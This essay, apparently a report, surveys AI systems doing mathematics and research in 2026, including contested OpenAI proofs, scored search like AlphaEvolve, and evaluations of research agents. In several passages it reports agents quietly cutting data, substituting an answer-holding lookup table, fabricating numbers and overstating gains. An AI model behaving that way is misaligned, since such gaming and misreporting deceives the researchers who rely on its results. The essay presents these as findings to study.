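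The agents also had a published method to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had constructed similar breakdowns by adding an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work and supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. On Epoch's range, the proof looks like a major extension of a known method.

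A rival team had used the same method. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on closely related problems, including the Euler equations with an outside force. He had worked with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee acting in a personal capacity, using several companies' models. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. It acknowledges that they were first on the forced Euler problem and claims the Navier–Stokes result as its own.

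Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's system may have benefited from more than rumours. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, he asked whether the company had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ a lot. That makes direct copying less likely, but a model could have learned a useful idea from the drafts and used it in a different proof. As with Mario Rodríguez Mestre's complaint about the enzyme, only the company has the records that could settle the matter.

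Lean has become part of such disputes. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it. OpenAI's Lean proof is good evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't match the paper. One lemma in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), while the closest Lean theorem requires five. That is a stronger assumption, so Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

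The three don't claim the paper is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has suggested its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So as of December, the theorem has strong support, but the written proof still needs ordinary review.

Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Their paper came out on 20 November. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result. The team had also not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

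### The October claims

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, which had worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI has since withdrawn three and revised fourteen. Stating the number of problems answers Tao's first complaint, because readers can work out that there was roughly one manuscript for every five or six problems. The withdrawals and revisions come to 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that isn't an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes in papers that nobody has read carefully.

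Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In December it still described its mathematical manuscripts as research material that needs checking. It would be wrong to count all 722 as discoveries. Each one also needs a literature search like the one that cut the number of Aletheia's new solutions from nine to five.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extended the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number. The conjecture is about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the October work on it as partly machine-checked.

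Another result was a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about puzzles with n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms reduce the base from 2 to about 1.3, and the hypothesis is that there is some base above 1 that no algorithm can beat. If OpenAI's refutation is right, then for any base above 1 (even 1.001), some algorithm is at least that fast on large puzzles. Computer scientists would then have to re-examine the many results they derived by assuming the hypothesis.

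OpenAI released the model's text, and by the end of October experts were only starting to work out what it meant. The Hindustan Times report mentions no Lean proof of the refutation or outside confirmation. As of December, it is safest to treat the refutation as a published claim.

OpenAI handled the third result differently. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize Problem about it has two parts, proving that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense as exact mathematics, and proving that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part, and kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside physicists examined it.

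On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members had checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. OpenAI convened the committee, so its approval is not entirely independent, but the members have published the code and anyone can now inspect it. The written proof has not been released, and the members do not claim to understand it fully.

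The committee compared the formal statement with the real problem, which Lean can't do. If that comparison was right, mathematicians now know that the theory exists, but they can't learn why by reading the proof. Some of its ideas are familiar, because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s.

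In a similar case, Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. The proof exists as Lean code, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% sure that it was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but another Hindustan Times article reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs.

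### A theorem inside another proof

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint about matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n × n grids by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 researchers had brought it down to about 2.371. The answer contains n² numbers, so the exponent can't go below 2, but many mathematicians expected that better methods could bring it as close to 2 as they liked.

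In its new preprint, OpenAI claims that the true exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling the side of the grids would then multiply the work by 2^2.25, or about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's method. OpenAI had claimed in October that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to 9/4. It now also claims that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, because any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

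Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was less surprised by the number than by the prospect of proving any limit above 2. Zhi-Wei Sun, a mathematician, claims that the best exponent is 2. If Sun's claim and OpenAI's concern the same kind of calculation, at least one of them is wrong.

The preprint's theorem allows division, but the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean formalisation covers only methods that never divide. This gap may be small, since Strassen showed in the 1970s that division usually helps little with such calculations. When the preprint came out, nobody had announced an independent review of the proof.

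The proof works by contradiction, using a different problem called element distinctness, the task of finding out whether any entry in a list appears twice. According to the preprint, if matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could build impossibly small circuits for this task. To show that such small circuits are impossible, the proof needs a lower limit on the size of circuits for the task.

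Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that limit while reading the preprint. They calculated that a circuit for a list of n items needs at least about

n × (log n)^a

logic gates, where a is some positive constant. For general circuits and comparable problems, researchers had only ever proved limits proportional to n. A limit of that kind allows a fixed number of gates per item, however long the list. Under the new one, the number of gates per item has to grow without end as the list gets longer. Williams described the problem as almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

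OpenAI had not announced this theorem. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its significance before publication. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) states that nobody at the company noticed, which goes further than Zamir did. The significance would have been easy to miss. The Russian report, published the day after the preprint, describes the limit in the proof as already known. Researchers already had limits of this kind for programs that can only compare items with each other, but not for circuits in general.

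The theorem is still unconfirmed. Fakti.bg reports that the Lean code does not fully verify it. A separate preprint of 4 December states the limit as a result in its own right, but it has had no peer review either. A Lean proof of the matrix result would normally check every step, including this one, but the Lean argument may differ from the written one, as it did in places for Navier–Stokes.

If the proof is right, had the model discovered the theorem before Zamir and Williams noticed it? Mathematicians have faced the same question with human authors. The 1981 paper answered Erdős's question, apparently without its authors realizing it, and Feng and colleagues still counted his problem as already solved. They also mention an Erdős conjecture that an example by Marshall Hall had disproved decades before Erdős posed it. By the same standard, the circuit theorem entered the literature on 24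 November, and Zamir and Williams later found it in OpenAI's preprint, as GPT-5 had found solutions in papers Bloom had missed.

A reasonable objection is that people usually expect a discoverer to know what they have found. The preprint used the limit as a step towards another result, so there is no sign that the model recognised it as important. Nobody could use the theorem or check it for mistakes until Zamir and Williams pointed it out. A system that writes hundreds of manuscripts will also produce many statements that nobody reads, and calling each one a discovery would make the word nearly useless.

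The objection is about recognition, though, and the model can have proved the theorem without recognising its importance. Lenat's AM likewise reached the primes, and Lenat recognised what they were. It seems fairest to credit the model with proving the circuit theorem and two readers with discovering that it mattered. That credit depends on the proof being correct. If someone finds an error in the step, the written argument about matrices also fails, and Zamir and Williams will have drawn attention to a flawed proof.

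## Research with a score to improve, and research without one

Agents have done well on research problems that have a score to improve, sometimes better than experts, but in 2026 they did much worse on problems without one. Matrix multiplication is one of the few research problems with such a score. For more than fifty years, researchers have measured progress on it by a single number, the exponent, and everyone agrees that lower is better.

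### Scored search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is the model case of scored search. A person gives it a program that already works, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a verifier that returns a score. The system then repeats five steps:

1. The harness picks a program from its store of earlier attempts, favouring high scores, and adds a few others as examples.
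2. A language model reads these programs with their scores and proposes a change to the code.
3. The harness runs the changed program.
4. The evaluator scores the output, starting with cheap tests so that broken programs don't take up time on the expensive ones.
5. The harness stores the promising programs with their scores and goes back to step 1.

The store also keeps some programs that aren't the best. Suppose the town with the new bus line wants to get as many pupils as possible to school before the bell, and has a simulator that counts how many each timetable gets there on time. The current timetable gets 410. One proposed change, leaving seven minutes earlier, gets 455. Another, running the route in reverse, gets 430. A search that kept only the best timetable would discard the reversed route, but combining it with the earlier departure might get 490. AlphaEvolve keeps several separate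 groups of programs for this reason, and occasionally moves programs between them.

With enough attempts, the search can find things that experts missed. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 grids using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the formulas.

### Scores in AI research

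AI research suits this method unusually well because a developer can train a small model quickly and measure its errors. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to improve its score on a fixed metric. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a model about the size of GPT-2, and reported that the agents beat its human baseline.

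Anthropic's automated researchers worked on a problem from AI safety. In a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually score a method by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

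share of gap closed = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If a weak model gets 60% of test questions right and a strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers instead, the method has closed 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap. Wen and colleagues reported that their agents improved on human work, though Kirgis and colleagues describe the comparison with humans as bounded. The result is good evidence that agents can search for training methods, but people chose the problem and the score.

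People may also keep an advantage on longer jobs. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 outperformed human experts on AI research tasks when both had little time, but did worse when both had a lot. The survey found no later results for those tests, and models have improved considerably since.

### When nobody can write the score

Without an evaluator, the harness has no basis for choosing which attempts to keep. One remedy is to score something easier to measure, but the search will then improve that substitute. In the timetable example, the search might raise its count by skipping a distant stop where only three pupils wait, because everyone else would get to school sooner. The town could forbid skipped stops once it noticed. To score answers to a question like "Why do pupils miss school?", someone would have to say what makes an explanation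 good before anyone had found a good one.

Agents also make substitutions of their own, which can happen without an error message. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 long runs in which agents tried to reproduce machine-learning experiments. Agents used less data or shorter training than the original without saying so. They replaced a component that was supposed to learn with a lookup table that already held the answer. They also tested methods at a scale too small for the claimed advantage to appear, then concluded there was none.

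A language model can give a score to anything, even an explanation of why pupils miss school. But a search that uses this score will find whatever the model rates highly, whether or not it is right. Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses had the same weakness.

An agent that chooses its own research questions may drift towards those whose answers can be scored. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

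### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without a score by using questions whose answers experts had found but not yet published. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent receives the question behind an unpublished paper and writes its own paper. The experts who wrote the original then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

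The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the "personas" of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect distribution shift in a kind of model that makes predictions from tables. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. This might happen to a model that predicts school attendance after a new school opens.

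Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented processors for experiments, and open access to the web. The researchers fixed a bug in the harness, extended the original deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but they gave no advice specific to either question.

The original authors rejected both papers. The personas paper got 2 out of 6 and the distribution-shift paper got 1 out of 6, the lowest grade.

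The agents' engineering was good. They debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews, and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas paper even got 3 out of 4 for originality. The trouble started when the first ideas didn't work, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed:

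- They misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The distribution-shift agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- They responded uncreatively to flaws in their research design. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
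- They didn't start over. The distribution-shift agent had ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days.
- They used time and money badly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

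The harness might have caused the first agent's failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly all of them recurred. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. But it found and used a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

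Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. These weaknesses could explain a grade of 3 where another reviewer would give a 4, but they explain little of why these papers were so poor. A better reason for caution is that both companies have since released stronger models.

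The coauthors also disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The agents' logged actions fit all of these explanations.

### Three papers with the findings removed

Du and Chung got more encouraging results in October with a different test. They took three papers that another leading conference, ICLR, had chosen for talks. They gave agents each paper's question and experimental materials but withheld the findings and switched off web access. Before the runs, they had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counted as recovered if the agents' final report stated it and supported it with evidence.

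Station is a system of six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In each round, every agent reads its messages and responds once. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, write to each other and publish papers in a shared archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, and a separate agent then writes the report.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep the agents from giving up on hard questions. In the first, one agent stops doing experiments and becomes the Supervisor. It makes each of the other agents stick to a written research proposal for at least 60 rounds and refuses nearly all requests to switch earlier, but it isn't allowed to suggest topics. The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 rounds and review its work as an outside expert would. In this review, the agent is prompted to consider whether it is just making small variations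 on a known method.

Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. A version of Codex in which one agent delegates to others recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model.

| Question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 | What Station mostly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program that learned a box-pushing game by trial and error form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% | That it plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets |
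| Do a language model's outputs follow a few simple underlying patterns that help to predict or generate text? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% | How to use the patterns to predict or generate text |
| How does a network that reads its inputs one at a time remember them over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% | How some networks abruptly forget what they no longer need |

Station did best on findings close to the question. In the language-model task, the question suggests that simple patterns exist. Every system recovered most of the findings that confirm this, and Station recovered all of them. But Station recovered only 18.5% of the findings about how to use the patterns. In the memory task, agents often tried to improve the network's memory, which they could measure with a score, whereas the original paper explained how the network remembers and forgets.

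Two added mechanisms, the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, account for only about 18 of the 70 percentage points by which Station leads Codex on the box-pushing task. Without them, Station still recovered 57.9% of the findings, while Codex recovered 6.1%. The systems also differ in their mix of models and their way of working, and Du and Chung don't claim to know which difference matters most.

Persistence may also matter less than they suggest. After 100 rounds, Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings across the three tasks, and the remaining 200 rounds added only 1.5 percentage points. An author of the box-pushing paper rated 24 proposals that weren't on the checklist and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, because they dwelt on minor details. This makes it less likely that the agents spent the later rounds on good ideas the checklist missed.

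No person intervened during the runs, but people had already put a good deal of research advice into the system. The reflection prompts include advice to break a hard problem into easier ones, to plan 60 rounds ahead, and not to dismiss a whole class of methods after one failed run. Supervisors give doctoral students this sort of advice, so it would count as human help under the audit used earlier for discoveries.

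Station's result is compatible with the rejection of the two papers, because Du and Chung gave credit for each part of a finding, while the graders in the shadow evaluation judged each paper as a whole. A report could recover six out of ten findings and still have an argument too weak to publish.

### Whether the models already knew the papers

The models in Station finished training between January 2025 and January 2026. The box-pushing paper came out in April 2025, so some of the models may have been trained on it. ICLR also posts submissions online during review, so drafts of all three papers could have been public before January 2026. Station did best on the oldest paper, as one would expect if the models had memorized it.

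There is also evidence that memory isn't the main explanation. Codex and AI Scientist-v2 used some of the same models but recovered far less. When Du and Chung asked the models directly, they didn't produce most of the findings. On the box-pushing task, Station missed planning from both ends, one of the paper's more distinctive findings, which a model that remembered the paper clearly might well have produced. A vague memory could still have helped by making the models more likely to try the right experiment.

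Stephen Chung has another connection to the test, as an author of both Station and the box-pushing paper. A GPT-5.5 agent scored the reports, and an author of the box-pushing paper checked the scoring without knowing which system had written each report. They agreed on 64 of 66 judgements. This supports the scoring but not the choice of questions and materials, which also affects how easily agents can find the answer.

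Du and Chung therefore ran two more tasks with no paper's findings to recover. The first was about subliminal learning, in which a model trained to favour cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to favour cats too. The agents found that the effect first grows and then shrinks as the number of trainable parameters in the second model increases. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' underlying models had finished training.

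This is good evidence that the agents found the pattern independently. But a later analysis by Lawrence Feng showed that the pattern disappears with enough data and a suitable training speed for each setting. The pattern that both the people and the agents found was apparently an artefact of their training settings.

The agents then found that the effect returns if training changes only the early layers of the second model. In one setting, the preference for cats rose from 4.4% to 30.2%. Du and Chung believe this finding is new, and they confirmed it themselves with four other animals.

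The second task was to reduce errors in models that answer questions about images. The agents halved the output of part of the last two layers while the model read the question, and correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. When Du and Chung tested the same model on 1,000 new examples, the gain was 0.8 points, small enough to be chance. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the idea has some merit, but the agents' own test greatly overstated the gain for the model they studied.

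### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment of this kind ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. Thirty-five laboratories contributed 936 agents, which produced 936 studies, mostly about language models and how agents do research. People set the broad themes, models and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages. One laboratory set up a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers.

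Times Higher Education reports that blind comparisons rated the agents' work above recent human preprints for rigour and below them for novelty and significance. The raters were two AI judges, according to a Russian report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), which gives their average scores for 202 agent papers and comparable human ones:

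| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The novelty scores differ by only 0.4 points here, but a separate count shows a much larger gap. According to Times Higher Education, 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. An average score can hide this difference if the judges give most competent papers about a 7. The count is more specific, so it is probably the better guide, although it also depends on what the person or program counting accepts as "genuinely new".

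The agents covered about as wide a range of topics as people did, but within those topics they kept choosing small, freely available models and slight variations on existing tests. The agents in a smaller experiment, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a similar weakness. They wrote five papers on questions of their own. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

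The high marks for rigour are less impressive than they look, because the judges worked from the text, and a paper can describe a careful experiment that its code doesn't carry out. The agents' journal required reviewers to run the code as well as read the manuscript, which caught errors that reviewers had missed by reading alone.

Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a Vietnamese report based on the Israeli science site Hayadan, gives results for 156 cases in which someone checked important review comments against the code and data. The main conclusion changed in 77 of them, or 49%. The report doesn't make clear whether the papers' conclusions changed or the reviewers' did, so either many of the papers were wrong or the reviewers' criticism was wrong about half the time. In both cases, reading the text was a poor way to tell whether a conclusion was right,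 and the AI judges' scores for rigour depended on the same kind of reading.

The agents corrected themselves in public, sometimes before anyone else noticed the error. Their papers also reported negative results as readily as positive ones, which human researchers often fail to do. But it is hard to say how much of this the agents did on their own. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories' own reports of how much people intervened have not been fully verified. The study of the experiment, published on 19 November, has also not been peer-reviewed.

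### What an accepted paper proves

Another way to test an agent is to submit its paper to reviewers who don't know who wrote it. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist, did this at an ICLR workshop in 2025. One of the three manuscripts they submitted scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

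Blind review removes one weakness of the shadow evaluation, since reviewers can't mark a paper down for being an AI's work. But it adds a lot of chance to the result. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and only 12 or 13 are the same, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements.

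Submitting several papers makes an acceptance more likely still. Suppose a mediocre paper has a 40% chance at a workshop. The chance that at least one of three gets in is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 0.78

The AI Scientist-v2 team reported all three submissions, so readers can make this allowance. But generating papers costs little money, so another developer could submit dozens and report only the success. Even when all the submissions are known, a reviewer with a few hours may not be able to tell whether a result is correct. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found invented numbers in its manuscripts and conclusions that the experiments didn't support.

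A workshop acceptance therefore shows that a system can produce a paper that looks reasonable to people in the field. That was an achievement in 2025, but we can't infer much from it about how often the system does good research.

AI reviewers are faster and cheaper than human experts, but their approval is weaker evidence. *ScientistTwo* (2026) claims that its system writes papers good enough for top conferences, which seems to contradict the two rejections by human experts. Its evaluation refers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that was also available to the agents in the shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues found this tool the most lenient of their reviewers, and it recommended accepting early drafts of the work that the experts later rejected. *ScientistTwo* also cites its nine figures and twelve tables as a sign that its experiments are ready for publication, but an agent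 can produce these easily. Until experts on the same questions have read the papers, the claim is much less secure than the two rejections.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI and Anthropic describe much more progress in automating their own research. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to intervene.

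Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model may be too generous when it rates a similar model's work, as the AI auditor in the data-analysis experiments may have been. But a consistent bias would affect the February and August ratings alike, so the increase is more believable than the exact figure.

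These numbers are compatible with the rejection of the two papers, because they measure different things. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks, and the agents in the shadow evaluation were good at those. They wrote the code, managed the machines and ran the experiments, but they failed at deciding which experiments were worth running and when to give up on an idea.

A laboratory's own researchers can make those decisions as the work goes on. Nobody was there to do so in the shadow evaluation. Someone who checked on the personas agent after five hours could have told it to test its other two methods before settling on one. That would have taken a minute and might have saved the project. The agent would still have done nearly all the work, and it might still have been rated as leading the task.

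AI companies also have an unusual amount of work that can be scored, such as making training faster or a model more accurate. An agent could do much of this work by trying many changes and keeping those that improve the score, without getting any better at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI development may not depend on the skills they tested, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work there is open-ended.

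A share of the work is also different from an increase in speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and agents did it instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and the whole would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check what the agents produce. It could also be larger, if cheap experiments let researchers try ideas that they would otherwise have skipped.

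Outsiders can check very little of this. In July OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document released with the model doesn't mention this work. The companies could run shadow evaluations on their own unpublished projects, where they have the questions and the experts, and publish the grades of every run.

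## How human and machine problem-solving compare

The agents that worked on the two unpublished NeurIPS questions stayed with failing approaches for days. Human researchers do this too, sometimes for decades. Psychologists have long studied how people get stuck on a problem and how they get unstuck, and researchers have given language models some tasks similar to those used in these studies.

### Three kinds of creativity

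Besides separating what is new to a system from what is new to the world, Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combining familiar ideas. Charles Darwin put Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply together with what breeders knew about selecting animals, and arrived at natural selection.
- Exploring a space, which means searching the possibilities that an accepted set of rules allows. The periodic table had an empty place for element 72, below zirconium. In 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy looked for it in zirconium ore and found hafnium.
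- Changing the space, by dropping or altering one of its rules. Around 1830 János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and worked out geometries that had previously seemed impossible.

The kinds overlap, since Darwin's combination also changed the rules of biology. AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by trying changes and scoring them, mostly explores. Changing the space is harder to automate, because a score written beforehand usually rewards what counted as good under the old rules.

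### The candle and the box

In the 1930s the German psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to fix small candles to a door at eye height. The objects on the table included candles, matches, tacks and some small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. Everyone solved the problem when Duncker left the boxes empty, but fewer than half did when he filled them with the candles, matches and tacks.

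Karl Duncker described an obstacle to problem-solving that he called functional fixedness. Someone who has just seen a box holding tacks thinks of it as a container, and so doesn't think to use it as a shelf. The answer often comes suddenly, when the person sees the box differently. Psychologists call this insight and distinguish it from working through a plan step by step.

The closest human parallel to an agent finding an unlisted tool is a person using a familiar object in a new way. The agent that needed walking distances for the bus-line study had to recognise that a journey-planning program could also measure how far a school is from its stop.

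### A teapot instead of a compass

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models to solve a series of problems without the usual tool. For example, they had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is usually associated with the compass, but the teapot works because you can trace its round bottom. They were also asked which object goes best with the missing tool, to test their knowledge of ordinary associations.

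The models read the problems as text. Yiu and colleagues ran each problem six times, once for each possible order of the options, because the order affected the answers. Guessing would score about 33%.

| | Picked the usual companion (ruler) | Picked the object that works (teapot) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
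| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse than guessing. Its errors came more from favoring the wrong object than from confusion about the objects, a pattern that resembles functional fixedness. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to discover new uses for tools.

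GPT-4's score makes that conclusion less certain. It was 9.3 points below the children's, but the standard error of the difference is about √(4.27² + 3.17²) = 5.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance. GPT-4 came out only about four months after text-davinci-003. Developers have since released many stronger models, so the 2023 scores are not good evidence of what models of 2025 or 2026 can't do.

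The test was also easier than finding a tool in practice, because the teapot was one of three options, whereas an agent usually has to think of the tool without being shown it. A mathematical proof from April 2026, described below, is a better test of that ability in a recent model.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Finding out whether a research idea works can take months, so most comparisons of human and machine ideas only ask experts how promising the ideas look. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford began with this kind of comparison. In 2024 they had 49 researchers in natural language processing write one idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce competing ideas. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the system's ideas as more novel.

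*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that could generate many more ideas than it needed. For each topic, it generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had experts carry out the ideas. They let 43 researchers choose topics they knew, then randomly assigned each an idea without revealing its source. Nineteen received an idea from a person and 24 one from the system. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 other experts reviewed blind.

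| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

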